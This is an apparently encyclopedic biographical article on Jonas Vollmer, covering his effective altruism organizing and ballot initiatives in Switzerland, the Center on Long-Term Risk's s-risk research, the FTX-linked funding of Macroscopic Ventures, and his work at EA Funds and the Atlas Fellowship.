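# Jonas Vollmer: from Swiss effective altruism organizing to the AI Futures Project

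## Education and early organizing in Switzerland

Jonas Vollmer is an organizer, grantmaker and manager who helped build the effective altruism movement in the German-speaking countries and later turned to risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and acts on them. Its members typically compare charities by what a given sum achieves, give away part of their income, and choose jobs with the same question in mind. Vollmer has held these posts:

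- Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity: active there by autumn 2015 and until at least late 2019. He also ran the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group that grew out of it.
- Sentience Politics, a Swiss animal advocacy group: unpaid board member from its independence in 2017.
- EA Funds, which pools individual donations and has appointed managers choose the grants: head, in post in December 2021.
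- Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship program for exceptional students: helped set it up after EA Funds.
- Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments: there by April 2025, and on its board and in its management in June 2026.
- AI Futures Project, the Berkeley nonprofit that published the scenario AI 2027: chief operating officer, raising money for it in 2025.

The later dates show when he is recorded as holding a position, not when he started. The December 2021 and April 2025 dates come from *Jonas Vollmer* on Scene Wiki, an unofficial index to the blog Astral Codex Ten. The June 2026 date comes from *Macroscopic Ventures* on OnlineInfo.ch, an unofficial copy of the Swiss commercial register. Vollmer himself reported on the AI Futures Project's fundraising on the funding site Manifund in September 2025.

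Vollmer's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists a bachelor's degree in medicine and a master's in economics, without universities or years. A different Jonas Vollmer, a German civic educator and the founder of Selbstbestimmt.Digital, appeared in 2018 at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society.

### From a humanist association to a foundation

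The Swiss group began in organized secular humanism. The Giordano Bruno Stiftung, a German humanist foundation, and its Swiss branch in Basel, GBS Switzerland, launched a joint project on effective altruism. The foundation's *Effective Altruism* made the case to donors using a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer, in which a passer-by can save a drowning child by wading into a pond and ruining a 500-euro suit. Almost everyone would do it. The foundation argued that anyone who accepts this cannot consistently keep 500 euros for luxuries when the same money would prevent suffering and death elsewhere. The argument works only if some charity can achieve this with the money, which is why the group cared so much about measured cost-effectiveness.

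A sister association, Effective Altruism Switzerland, gained tax-deductible status slightly earlier, so some large early donations and some employees appeared in its accounts. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's accounts, the two associations together spent CHF 795,369 in 2014, 62% of it on grants to other charities. In November 2015 GBS Switzerland transferred its activities and funds to the new foundation, and the sister association dissolved the next month. Spending for 2015 was CHF 1.12 million, 65% of it on grants. The group's own projects and staff cost less than CHF 400,000 a year.

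The psychologist Lucius Caviola describes himself as a co-founder and former director of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). The philosopher Adriano Mannino was another co-founder and its president. When Mannino resigned, EAF called him the main creative mind behind many of its activities and gave several reasons for his departure, including strategic differences with its management. EAF's executive management had changed at the end of 2016. According to its *Annual Review 2017*, the new managers concluded that the organization had grown too fast and without enough long-term planning. Staff had doubled in 2016, from about 12.5 full-time equivalents to 25, and fell to 18.5 in 2017. Half of that drop was due to Sentience Politics leaving EAF.

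Records of this work describe Vollmer's tasks more than his titles. In 2015 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) told would-be volunteers to ask him if they were unsure how to contribute. In 2017 he and his colleagues Stefan Torges and Max Daniel ran workshops for more than 120 people at a seminar of the Studienstiftung, Germany's most prestigious student scholarship foundation. The annual review mentions him in connection with the workshops and as a board member of Sentience Politics, but doesn't give him a position at EAF in either case. In its plans for 2018, EAF asked donors who wanted to give €5,000 or more for work on development aid to write to him.

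### Raising for Effective Giving

The group's best-known project came out of an argument about ranking charities. According to *Poker Players Use Science To Effectively Give To Charities* (Goldstein, 2014), an NPR report, some newspaper articles had objected to Mannino's rankings on the ground that all charity deserves praise. Mannino then looked for people who had money and took rankings for granted. Mutual friends put him in touch with Liv Boeree, a professional poker player who had begun to wonder what she was contributing to the world. She went to Switzerland, where he convinced her over dinner.

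Raising for Effective Giving (REG) started in July 2014 at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Raising for Effective Giving* credits the poker players Boeree, Igor Kurganov, Phil Gruissem and Stefan Huber with founding it. The Giordano Bruno Stiftung says its Swiss branch co-founded REG. None of these accounts mentions Vollmer, so his connection to REG is through the organization that housed it.

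Players who joined REG promised at least 2% of their winnings and wore its patch at the table. Martin Jacobson wore one when he won the 2014 world championship and $10 million, and he gave $250,000, or 2.5%. One of REG's main criteria for choosing charities was the cost of saving one life, which led it to favor deworming programs and malaria nets over well-known charities. REG also supported causes where this measure is of little use, such as animal protection. In 2017 the poker site PokerStars gave about $230,000 through REG to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, both of which studied risks from advanced AI.

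By the end of 2017, REG had raised about €3 million from the poker world, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). EAF thought the project had reached its limit there because extra activity no longer brought in extra money. Attempts to extend the model to e-sports, daily fantasy sports, corporate giving and finance had all failed. EAF decided to maintain only the most important poker contacts and set a target of $2 million for 2018.

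REG achieved more than twice that target. In 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) recorded $9,968,506 in donations to other charities through REG and its regranting service, which accepted tax-deductible donations in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands and forwarded them to charities without tax-deductible status. EAF estimated that 56% of the total would not have reached those charities otherwise. Most of the year's donations came from the Double Up Drive, a December campaign that REG helped run, in which wealthy donors matched what others gave.

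EAF estimated its own influence differently for the two services. For the Double Up Drive, it registered $5.44 million and took credit for $3.25 million. It counted all of the matching money, reasoning that the matchers had learned about effective altruism through REG. For other donors of $10,000 or more, it looked at giving histories and asked the donors and the charities. Where it knew nothing, it took credit for only 10% of the money. It then applied the average, 15%, to smaller donors it had no information on.

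For regranting, EAF asked how much people would have given without the tax deduction. It assumed that a 1% rise in the price of giving cuts donations by 1%. If *A* is the amount given and *t* the donor's marginal tax rate, this yields

extra donations = *A* × (1 − √(1 − *t*))

With EAF's tax rates, that makes about 18% of a German donation additional, 9% of a Swiss one and 21% of a Dutch one. The results for 2018, with staff time priced at what a very well-paid job would have earned for charity, look like this:

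| | Extra donations credited | Expenses | Value of staff time | Return per dollar of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REG | $5,160,173 | $68,505 | $150,000 | about $24 |
| Regranting | $385,609 | $102,758 | $225,000 | about $1.20 |

So nearly all of the benefit came from the poker players, while regranting barely covered the cost of the time it took. The cost split between the two is based on a rough formula, and the REG figure depends heavily on the claim that the matchers would not have found effective altruism some other way. EAF conceded that some probably would have, but thought the effect was minor because REG dominated poker giving. That seems plausible for poker, but EAF was judging its own work. Even if half of the credited money would have arrived anyway, REG would still have returned about $12 per dollar.

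Caviola puts REG's total at more than $14 million. That figure is undated and not adjusted for gifts that would have been made anyway, so it is not comparable with the $5.16 million for 2018.

### Ballot initiatives

Swiss citizens can force a binding vote on a city, cantonal or national proposal by collecting enough signatures. The legislature often responds with a counterproposal. Vollmer's circle saw these initiatives as a cheap way to influence public spending and laws, and first used them to campaign for animals.

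EAF dates the launch of Sentience Politics to 2014, though the accounts already put about a quarter of 2013 spending under that name. Over three years, Sentience Politics started five initiatives and two campaigns. In November 2017, by then independent, it won its first major vote, when 60% of voters in Zurich backed environmentally friendly food in the city. According to a note in *EAF's ballot initiative doubled Zurich's development aid*, Vollmer's account of a later vote, the main idea behind these food initiatives was to reduce meat consumption and promote veganism. The original texts mentioned plant-based and animal-friendly food, but the counterproposals kept only words like "sustainable". EAF rated the initiatives moderately successful for animals but had not had time to measure their effects.

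The later vote concerned development aid, and Vollmer's work on it is his best documented from these years. In spring 2016 EAF launched an initiative asking Zurich to spend 1% of its budget on highly effective aid organizations. This would have raised the city's aid spending from about $3 million a year to $87 million. In *Fundraiser*, his appeal for donations, Vollmer estimated the expected gain at $30 million, starting from a base rate of 11% for initiatives passing. Paid collectors and volunteers, mostly animal rights activists, gathered more than the 3,000 signatures needed, and EAF submitted them that November.

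The city council and influential charities objected to the proposal almost immediately. They thought the increase was extreme and disliked the emphasis on randomized controlled trials, which assign aid at random to measure its effect. Vollmer later estimated that the original initiative had less than a 1% chance of passing. He blamed internal disagreements that EAF had not taken the time to settle, and said his appeal had relied too heavily on point estimates. EAF planned to withdraw the initiative before the vote and hope for a good counterproposal.

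The city's first draft of a counterproposal did not mention effectiveness. On June 28, 2018, Vollmer presented the case to the council's financial commission and persuaded its members to make significant changes in return for a promise to withdraw the original proposal. The new text set aid at 0.3 to 1 tax percentage points, or about $5 million to $17 million a year. It tied grants to the available research on effectiveness and cost-effectiveness, and let the city pay less, or nothing, when its finances were in deficit. The council adopted it by 79 votes to 38. The version that reached voters was far smaller than the original proposal, which demanded 1% of the city's budget. Caviola gives that 1% figure as the result.

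Vollmer gave the counterproposal a 77% chance of passing. Three quarters of past counterproposals in Zurich had passed, and polls showed broad support for more foreign aid. Noémie Zurlinden, a doctoral student in development economics, and Patrick Stadler, a former aid agency employee, coordinated EAF's side of the campaign. The measure passed on November 17, 2019, with 69.7% in favor and a turnout of 36%. Vollmer expected the aid budget to rise to around $8 million a year.

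Vollmer later estimated the initiative's cost at about $220,000. Only around $23,000 of this was cash, for signatures, other salaries and the vote campaign; nearly all the rest was the value of senior staff time. He estimated that the initiative would generate $20 million to $160 million in future aid, discounted to present value, or $80 to $1,100 for each dollar spent. However, he guessed that direct cash transfers to the very poor might do 1 to 10 times as much good per dollar as the city's new aid budget. Measured against the top charities of GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, the initiative raised the equivalent of only $1.40 to $50 per dollar spent.

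Vollmer listed higher taxes or cuts elsewhere in Zurich's budget as a cost, but did not estimate their size. His ratios therefore show the return on the movement's own money, which is a fair test for a fundraiser but not a full measure of the benefit to the world. He also said it was unclear how the city would allocate the extra funds, and expected much of the money to go to large local charities. EAF could do little about that. By then it had turned to research on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a vastly larger scale than any so far. That work later moved to London. The Swiss foundation has been in formal liquidation since December 16, 2024, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation.

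Later animal initiatives faced harder contests and lost. A proposal to give primates basic rights survived a challenge in the Swiss supreme court, but 74.7% of voters then rejected it. The largest initiative was a national constitutional amendment to abolish factory farming, which Vollmer helped draft and Sentience Politics launched in 2017. It failed in September 2022 with 37% in favor.

Vollmer wrote afterwards that he had given the amendment a 3% chance of passing and expected about 44% support. Those numbers are consistent because an amendment needs a majority of voters and also a majority in most cantons, and rural cantons tend to be conservative. He correctly expected it to fail, as did most people who knew the rules. His estimate of support was easier to test, and it was seven points too high. His 77% for Zurich looks better, but he published both forecasts after the results were in,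 and two votes are too few to judge a forecaster by.

He said he was mildly disappointed by the result. Early polls had shown 55% in favor, and the opposing campaign had roughly five times the money. He still found it encouraging that 37% of a mostly meat-eating electorate had voted for measures that would cost them something every day. He criticized the animal movement's planning. He thought activists compared the short-term cost-effectiveness of single projects and rarely asked when meat substitutes would match meat on price and taste, or how many people would then give up meat. With those answers, they could decide whether to let an initiative like this one fail or to put $5 million and an experienced campaign team behind it.

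## The Center on Long-Term Risk and the foundation now called Macroscopic Ventures

While the Zurich aid campaign was still running, EAF gave up most of the work it was known for. By the end of 2019 its main aim was to reduce s-risks from advanced AI, and Vollmer was one of the two people managing the change.

### The case for working on s-risks

Conflict between AI systems became the group's main research topic. For example, one powerful AI system might act for people who care about suffering, while a rival system wants its resources. The rival could threaten to create a vast number of digital minds (computer programs that can feel) and make them suffer unless the first system gives way. If it refuses, the rival may carry out the threat so that others take the next one seriously. Neither system has to want suffering for its own sake. DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* compares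 such conflicts to wars, which can also leave every side worse off than a deal would have. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer program could ever suffer.

The case for prioritizing s-risks assumes that future beings could vastly outnumber those alive today and that people now can predictably affect their lives. Another premise is that preventing intense suffering ranks high on many moral views, including some that also value happiness. The final premise is that a few very bad outcomes may account for most expected suffering, so avoiding them would achieve more than improving an average future. AI is relevant because a powerful system could pursue the same goals for a very long time, and the people who build the first such systems may be able to influence those goals.

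The main objection to working on s-risks is that the worst outcomes are too unlikely. According to *S-risks*, a profile by the movement's career advice organization, 80,000 Hours, outcomes worse than human extinction are probably much less likely than extinction. DiGiovanni largely accepts this, but replies that very few people work on the problem, so an extra person might achieve a lot. He adds that steering AI systems away from the worst behavior may be easier than making them do everything people want, though both replies are guesses. Someone who thinks preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness can accept the low odds and still put s-risks first. For everyone else, the case depends on how much today's research can change, and there is little evidence on that.

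### From several causes to one

The research group began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists Vollmer and Caviola as co-founders. For years the group was one of several projects. The plans for 2018 that Vollmer posted for the Effective Altruism Foundation allocated it 33% of a provisional budget of CHF 953,679. Community building in the German-speaking countries received 28%, fundraising 24% and research on wild animal suffering 14%.

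Stefan Torges became co-executive director alongside Vollmer in 2018. In *Our plans for 2019*, Torges and Vollmer announced that EAF would hand most of its community building to local groups and other organizations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism. They also wrote that EAF had changed its strategy too slowly. Its fundraising had worked for established charities but not for the individual scholars and little-known research groups it now wanted to support. In January 2019 the wild animal project merged with another group and left EAF.

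REG, the poker fundraising project, raised far more than it cost, but only about 34% of the money from 2018 went to charities working on the long-term future. EAF kept REG going without trying to expand it, and dropped its plans to advise other wealthy donors. EAF doubted that REG could grow much, so the decision not to expand it probably meant few lost donations. If REG could have grown, giving up those donations would have been justified only if s-risk research did far more good per dollar than the charities poker players supported.

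In 2019 EAF moved its headquarters from Berlin to London, to be near other researchers in London and Oxford and to make hiring easier. Its budget per full-time position rose from about $77,000 in 2019 ($925,000 for 12 positions) to about $134,000 in 2020 ($994,000 for 7.4 positions), as EAF had lost its free office space in Berlin and London was a more expensive place to live. Some supporters thought the managers had not considered the move carefully. In the plans for 2020, Vollmer conceded that EAF had explained the move badly to some people and that the managers had not foreseen how far the turn to s-risks would change their employees' daily work.

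In March 2020 Vollmer announced that the Foundational Research Institute would become the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and take over most of the Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF) activities. The old name had struck people as grandiose for such a small group, and British law restricts use of the word "institute". According to EAF's *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020), the team chose from more than 600 ideas and left "suffering" out of the name because academics tended to associate the word with activism or direct charity.

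Vollmer left later that year to run EA Funds and became an unpaid advisor to CLR. According to CLR, EAF transferred CLR's operations to an independent UK charity at the end of 2021, after he had left. CLR still works on worst-case risks from AI. One of its two current research agendas grew out of the one it was following when Vollmer left. That agenda is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off.

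### Research and grants under Vollmer

Vollmer managed the group rather than doing its research. *Launching the EAF Fund*, published by the Effective Altruism Foundation in 2018, listed his duties as strategic direction, communication with the effective altruism community and general management. Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics, was the main author of the technical research agenda, which covered how AI systems might make believable promises to each other and how they could bargain without destructive conflict. One idea was to give an AI system a surrogate goal, something harmless that it would give as much weight as its real goals. An opponent would then threaten the harmless thing, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody.

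EAF ran three workshops on these questions in 2019. The largest, near San Francisco, brought together 21 researchers from places including DeepMind and OpenAI. On average, they rated it about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. Ratings given right after an event are weak evidence of its effect, but EAF also said the workshops had shaped some participants' later work. Vollmer wrote that EAF had fallen short of its goals for written research, and that the team lacked a lead researcher with academic and management experience.

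Grantmaking also grew more slowly than planned. In November 2018, EAF launched a fund for s-risk research managed by Vollmer, Lukas Gloor and Brian Tomasik, any two of whom could approve a grant. The fund had $68,638 at the time and expected to allocate $400,000 to $1.5 million in its first year. It made six grants worth $221,306 in its first application round. Another $600,000 was still unspent in December 2019, partly because EAF had failed to hire an analyst to help choose grants. Vollmer advised donors who liked the fund to give to EAF instead, since the fund could not use much more money.

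One of its earliest grants was $27,450 to Daniel Kokotajlo, a doctoral student, so that he could stop teaching and work full-time on AI and decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. Kokotajlo later became CLR's lead researcher, went on to OpenAI, and now leads the AI Futures Project, where Vollmer works.

In response to the fund's launch, a reader pointed out that EAF's definition of an s-risk covered a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, or ten billion happy individuals for each unhappy one, and asked whether the fund thought extinction would be better. One of Vollmer's fellow managers replied that some managers personally leaned that way, but that Vollmer would consider such a future vastly better than extinction. The manager added that these personal views would not affect grants, because the fund avoided actions that were very bad on other plausible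 moral views.

CLR later redefined s-risks as risks of suffering that is significant compared with all expected future suffering. This excludes small amounts of suffering in an otherwise good future, but another reader noticed that a disaster can stop counting as an s-risk only because people become more worried about a different one.

### An agreement on how to discuss the future

People who care most about suffering can reach an alarming conclusion. If the future will contain more bad than good, human extinction might look like an improvement, and someone might try to bring it about. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, tried to make this less likely. They thought the danger came from a combination of three beliefs:

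- The future will probably be bad overall.
- One should do whatever seems best by one's own calculation, even against common sense and most other people's values.
- One should take ideas literally and act on them.

EAF already argued against the second belief and did not want to discourage the third, which it considered a core idea of effective altruism, so it asked people to promote the first less. The guidelines recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without discussing how the future could be bad overall. Writers who did discuss it should include some of the best opposing arguments and describe suffering graphically only where their point required it. If cooperation and honesty conflicted, they should choose honesty. The guidelines also asked readers to tell Vollmer about anyone who advocated serious violence in the name of doing good.

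Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, wrote a counterpart to the guidelines, addressed to people who worked mainly on preventing extinction. *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* asked them to pay more attention to the concerns of people focused on suffering. Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and several prominent philosophers endorsed it. In July 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million over two years.

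Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who had worked at the Foundational Research Institute, thought this looked like paying people to keep quiet. Knutsson (2019) pointed out that Beckstead was one of the grant's two investigators. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. He asked both Open Philanthropy and Torges whether the grant had depended on them, but neither answered the question. Knutsson also complained about Vollmer. After a forum user posted about a paper of Knutsson's that challenged moral views like Beckstead's, Vollmer told Knutsson that he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing.

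Knutsson's evidence comes largely from private conversations and does not prove that the grant had conditions. But EAF's own documents connect the guidelines to funding. The guidelines listed better access to large donors among their benefits. In December 2019, Vollmer wrote that he expected them to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and mentioned the Open Philanthropy grant in the same sentence. Funding was therefore part of the reason for the guidelines, alongside a serious concern about violence.

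The secrecy is harder to defend, because EAF asked academics who did not work for it to follow rules that their readers knew nothing about. Vollmer conceded that EAF should have sought feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner, and EAF then made them public. One commenter still thought the arrangement was unequal, because other groups gave up little by mentioning s-risks, which nearly everyone already agrees would be terrible, while people focused on suffering had to soften the case for their own values. EAF replied that the two documents contained similar requests and that balanced arguments would persuade more people.

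### FTX tokens and a new foundation

A second foundation, with far more money, involved some of the same people. It started in Switzerland in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research, became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and is now called Macroscopic Ventures. Vollmer reportedly spent about four years on its board while holding other jobs. His biography on the AI 2027 website says he helps manage the foundation, which is consistent with the foundation's entry in the commercial register. The blog Astral Codex Ten has called him a venture capitalist there.

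Much of the foundation's early money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange launched in 2019 by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist. Bankman-Fried also controlled a trading firm, Alameda Research. In November 2022 a news report showed that Alameda's assets consisted largely of FTT, a digital token issued by FTX, and other tokens tied to Bankman-Fried. The price of FTT collapsed and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX could not pay them, because it had let Alameda use billions of dollars of their money, and it filed for bankruptcy that month. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

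Ruairi Donnelly was one of Alameda's first employees and then FTX's chief of staff. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Investment Policy* (2019), he was also president of its board in December 2019, when Vollmer was running the organization. According to *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, FTX let early employees buy FTT for 5 cents each, weeks before public trading opened at $1. Donnelly had $562,000 of his salary converted into 11.2 million tokens. At his request, FTX sent them as a grant to the foundation now called Macroscopic Ventures, which he had co-founded. At the opening price they were worth about $11 million, 20 times the salary he had given up. The foundation made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still worked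 at FTX.

How much the foundation made in total is unclear. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* gives $150 million first as the proceeds of the sales and later as the foundation's total assets. Total assets is more likely, because the foundation can't have earned that much from 11.2 million tokens at around $1 each, and the article also says that the roughly $30 million stuck at FTX was 20% of its wealth.

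The bankruptcy froze that $30 million, and Donnelly tried to sell the foundation's claim to it for a fraction of its value. FTX's new management had announced that it would try to recover the company's donations to charities and political campaigns. Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, answered in a court filing on February 14, 2023, that the donated tokens "were not FTX’s funds". On this account, the tokens were Donnelly's pay and he could give them to anyone. The conversion of his salary supports that, even though FTX delivered the tokens as a grant. But the conversion doesn't settle whether a charity should keep profits that depended on an insider price at a company that went on to defraud its customers. Neither account of the gift mentions Vollmer.

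### Grants and the stake in Anthropic

The foundation's wealth had already fallen by more than half before FTX failed. An older version of its EA Forum entry put its equity at around $550 million in September 2021, mostly in assets that were hard to sell. By July 2022 it had about $200 million, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* entry. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply between those dates, which probably explains part of the drop.

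Its first large grants funded the kind of research CLR was doing. In May 2021 it committed $15 million, about 15 times CLR's 2020 budget, to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can work together and avoid conflict. In September 2021 it committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a laboratory on the same subject led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. Caspar Oesterheld, a former CLR researcher, became the laboratory's assistant director. The foundation has also funded CLR itself.

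Macroscopic Ventures gave around $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum's current entry. Its priorities include conflict between AI systems, the welfare of AI systems, and the danger that malevolent or fanatical people will misuse AI. In 2026 it described itself as a team of 14 that made up to $100 million a year in grants and investments and counted animal welfare among its causes. It expected to spend significantly more in the coming years.

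The foundation's best-known investment is in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. The foundation took part in Anthropic's first two funding rounds, which raised $124 million and $580 million, according to the EA Forum. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the first, and Bankman-Fried led the second. The blog Astral Codex Ten called the investment a practical form of successful AI forecasting. It was a good bet, but one success is weak evidence of forecasting skill, and the blog credited the foundation, not Vollmer personally.

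By April 2025 Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, according to the Astral Codex Ten post quoted by Scene Wiki. The size and value of Macroscopic's stake are not public.

Any Anthropic shares that Macroscopic still holds give it a conflict of interest. It funds AI governance work that may lead to rules that cost Anthropic money, while its own budget may rise and fall with Anthropic's value. Selling the shares would remove the conflict, but Macroscopic would forgo any further gains.

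## Running EA Funds and the Atlas Fellowship

In 2020 Vollmer became executive director of EA Funds, based in Oxford. EA Funds had started in 2017 inside the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs events, courses and the EA Forum. Its donors give to one of four funds:

- Animal Welfare Fund: mainly work for farmed animals.
- Global Health and Development Fund: health and poverty programs, chosen by GiveWell's staff.
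- Long-Term Future Fund: work on the long-run future of humanity, especially risks from AI.
- EA Infrastructure Fund: projects that help other projects, such as student groups, research and fundraising.

Except at the global health fund, committees choose the grants. Michael Aird, who joined the infrastructure fund in 2021, described its procedure in the EA Infrastructure Fund's *Ask us anything!* (2021). One manager investigates an application, asks outsiders for their opinions (about three per approved grant), and recommends a decision. The other managers then have five days to vote. The investigator's score counts double, so if the investigator gives a score of *s*₀ and *n* colleagues give *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the result is

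(2*s*₀ + *s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / (*n* + 2)

The fund makes the grant if this average is above a threshold. Usually only about two people vote. If they are the investigator and one colleague, the investigator's vote has two-thirds of the weight. Aird said the investigator's recommendation usually stood. An advisor then checks for problems before any money goes out. Managers spent about one hour per $10,000 granted, which made Aird uneasy at first.

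### New fund managers

Vollmer initially planned to separate EA Funds from CEA's management and to do more active grantmaking, which means helping to start useful projects instead of waiting for applications. Both plans appear in Vollmer's *The EA meta fund is now the EA infrastructure fund* (2020), which announced the name change after a trademark complaint. EA Funds began operating independently that December, though it remained legally part of CEA.

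The more urgent problem was a shortage of people. Fund managers were volunteers without fixed terms, several expected to leave soon, and the funds received a record number of applications in November 2020. In *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*, Vollmer and Sam Deere (2021) described how they looked for replacements between December 2020 and February 2021. Existing managers, trustees and advisors suggested candidates, who could suggest others, and the jobs were not advertised. Sixty-six new people applied. Each evaluated a grant and proposed ideas for active grantmaking, or sent in similar earlier work. In most cases, at least two reviewers graded the work without knowing whose it was. Vollmer and three CEA trustees, including Nick Beckstead, made the final choice. The new managers got two-year terms and could charge $40 an hour.

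Vollmer and Deere defended the private search by arguing that managers control large sums and see sensitive data, so EA Funds needed people whose record it could check. They added that candidates recommended by their own contacts did better on the anonymous tests than candidates suggested by other applicants. But both groups came from the same network, so the comparison doesn't show how outsiders would have done. They conceded that relying too much on informal references could produce an echo chamber.

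A forum user, Brian Tan, asked for public applications at least for guest managers, who served for a single round. Vollmer replied that if 200 people each spent an hour applying, that would take 200 hours, while five guest managers would work only about 250 hours in total. Tan suggested a ten-minute form instead, which would cut the applicants' time to about 33 hours. Vollmer said this could be a good idea once EA Funds had a faster way to screen people.

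Another reader objected that everyone on the infrastructure fund seemed to be a longtermist, someone who prioritizes improving the far future. The fund paid for much of the movement's growth, so its managers' views could shape the whole movement. Vollmer agreed that the fund needed more varied views and said he wanted to add managers focused on present-day problems. But far more of the strong applicants had been longtermists, and he planned to keep choosing managers mostly by their test results. A commenter on the EA Infrastructure Fund's first grant report under the new team (2021) worried that the fund would become a second Long-Term Future Fund, against its donors' wishes.

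Vollmer also wanted riskier work in global health. He proposed a fund that would accept many failures for the sake of a few large successes, and suggested tobacco taxes, research on neglected diseases and policy advocacy. As a past success, he cited effective altruists' part in moving £2.5 billion of British aid toward research on neglected tropical diseases. He also mentioned ballot initiatives, like the one he had worked on in Zurich, but thought they were harder to scale up. A GiveWell employee replied that the existing fund could already support policy advocacy and had no minimum standard of evidence.

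### Grants and the question session

Vollmer was interim chair of the infrastructure fund until July 2021, when he appointed Max Daniel, a former colleague from the Effective Altruism Foundation, to succeed him. He had only a consultative vote on the first round's grants. According to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), the managers made 26 grants totaling $1,221,178 from 58 applications, excluding those they rejected immediately. One grant paid $41,868 for workshops to help talented teenagers apply effective altruist ideas to their lives. Vollmer would soon work with the same age group on a far larger budget.

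In June 2021 the fund's managers answered questions from the public. One was how to divide the credit for a grant's results, which matters to people deciding whether to earn money for donations or run projects themselves. Vollmer offered these numbers, which he said he was making up:

| | Typical grant | Grant the managers actively helped create |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | 8% | 8% |
| Grantmakers | 10% | 30% |
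| Rest of the fund's staff and systems | 7% | 12% |
| Grantee | 75% | 50% |

Vollmer thought the movement had plenty of money and too few promising applications, so he gave donors little credit and favored a low bar for grants. Turning money into growth for the movement had proven hard, and he would usually take an opportunity to do so "even if it seems expensive or unlikely to succeed". He thought a decision about $100,000 deserved about as much attention as one about 100 hours of a senior employee's time, and he preferred to use the time this saved to help projects succeed. But he warned that routinely funding mediocre work would give applicants little reason to do outstanding work.

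Vollmer's colleagues were more cautious. Michelle Hutchinson wanted most donors to be able to understand every grant at least roughly, and pointed out that nobody else could cancel a harmful grant once she had made it. Another manager would rather have made 30% fewer grants and saved the money. Vollmer first asked whether anyone should fund a project. If it was too strange for the fund's donors, he could send it to a private funder.

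In the next round the fund approved 71% of the applications it considered, for a total of $1,700,346. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) wrote in *May-August 2021* that this rate seemed high at first and that they had asked Vollmer for a quick check. He thought very few of the grants fell below the bar. Since he had argued for a low bar and ran the organization, his approval is little evidence that the rate was justified. The case for low standards also depended on money staying plentiful, and FTX's failure the next year removed a large source of funding.

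### Private grants

In November 2021 EA Funds stopped requiring grantees to accept a public report about their grant. In *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, Asya Bergal and Vollmer (2021) said that declining a report would very rarely affect an individual's chances of funding, though it might slightly hurt an established organization's. If the fund managers were uncomfortable using the fund's money for a private grant, they might pass the application to another funder.

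Devon Fritz, a forum user, objected that donors could no longer see what they were paying for. Bergal replied that some people had not applied because of the reports. For example, someone might want money for mental health support without future employers knowing. Fritz suggested publishing totals for each kind of grant without names. Bergal liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of even broad categories.

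Fritz's compromise would have resolved most of the objection, since a total for mental health support doesn't identify anyone if it covers enough people. In April 2022 Caleb Parikh, the new interim head of EA Funds, told another worried donor that the organization referred private grants to private funders. But in January 2025 a reader reported that the Animal Welfare Fund had listed a large grant without disclosing it publicly.

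EA Funds was also slow to publish its rules on conflicts of interest. In March 2021 Vollmer told a reader he hoped to do so within weeks. When the reader asked again in January 2022, Vollmer posted a draft and said EA Funds was short of staff. Under the draft, managers were to stay out of decisions about friends, partners, housemates and close colleagues, except where nobody else could judge an application well.

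Vollmer left between that exchange and Parikh's message in April. The infrastructure fund gave out $2.9 million in its two 2021 rounds. EA Funds moved more than $35 million through all four funds in 2022, but he was gone for most of that year. Vollmer had recruited more fund managers, but the work had stayed part-time. EA Funds rejoined CEA in mid-2025, and in 2026 its new director wrote that each fund needed a full-time leader because stretched part-time managers had left some applicants waiting too long.

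### The Atlas Fellowship

Vollmer's next project was the Atlas Fellowship, a program to find talented people before they reached university. In April 2022 he, Ashley Lin and Sydney Von Arx announced $50,000 scholarships and a free summer program for about 100 students aged 14 to 19, in *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022). The founders thought many gifted teenagers wasted their time on activities meant to impress universities. Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, FTX's grantmaking program, had each given $5 million by July, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* entry. A hundred scholarships would use half of that $10 million.

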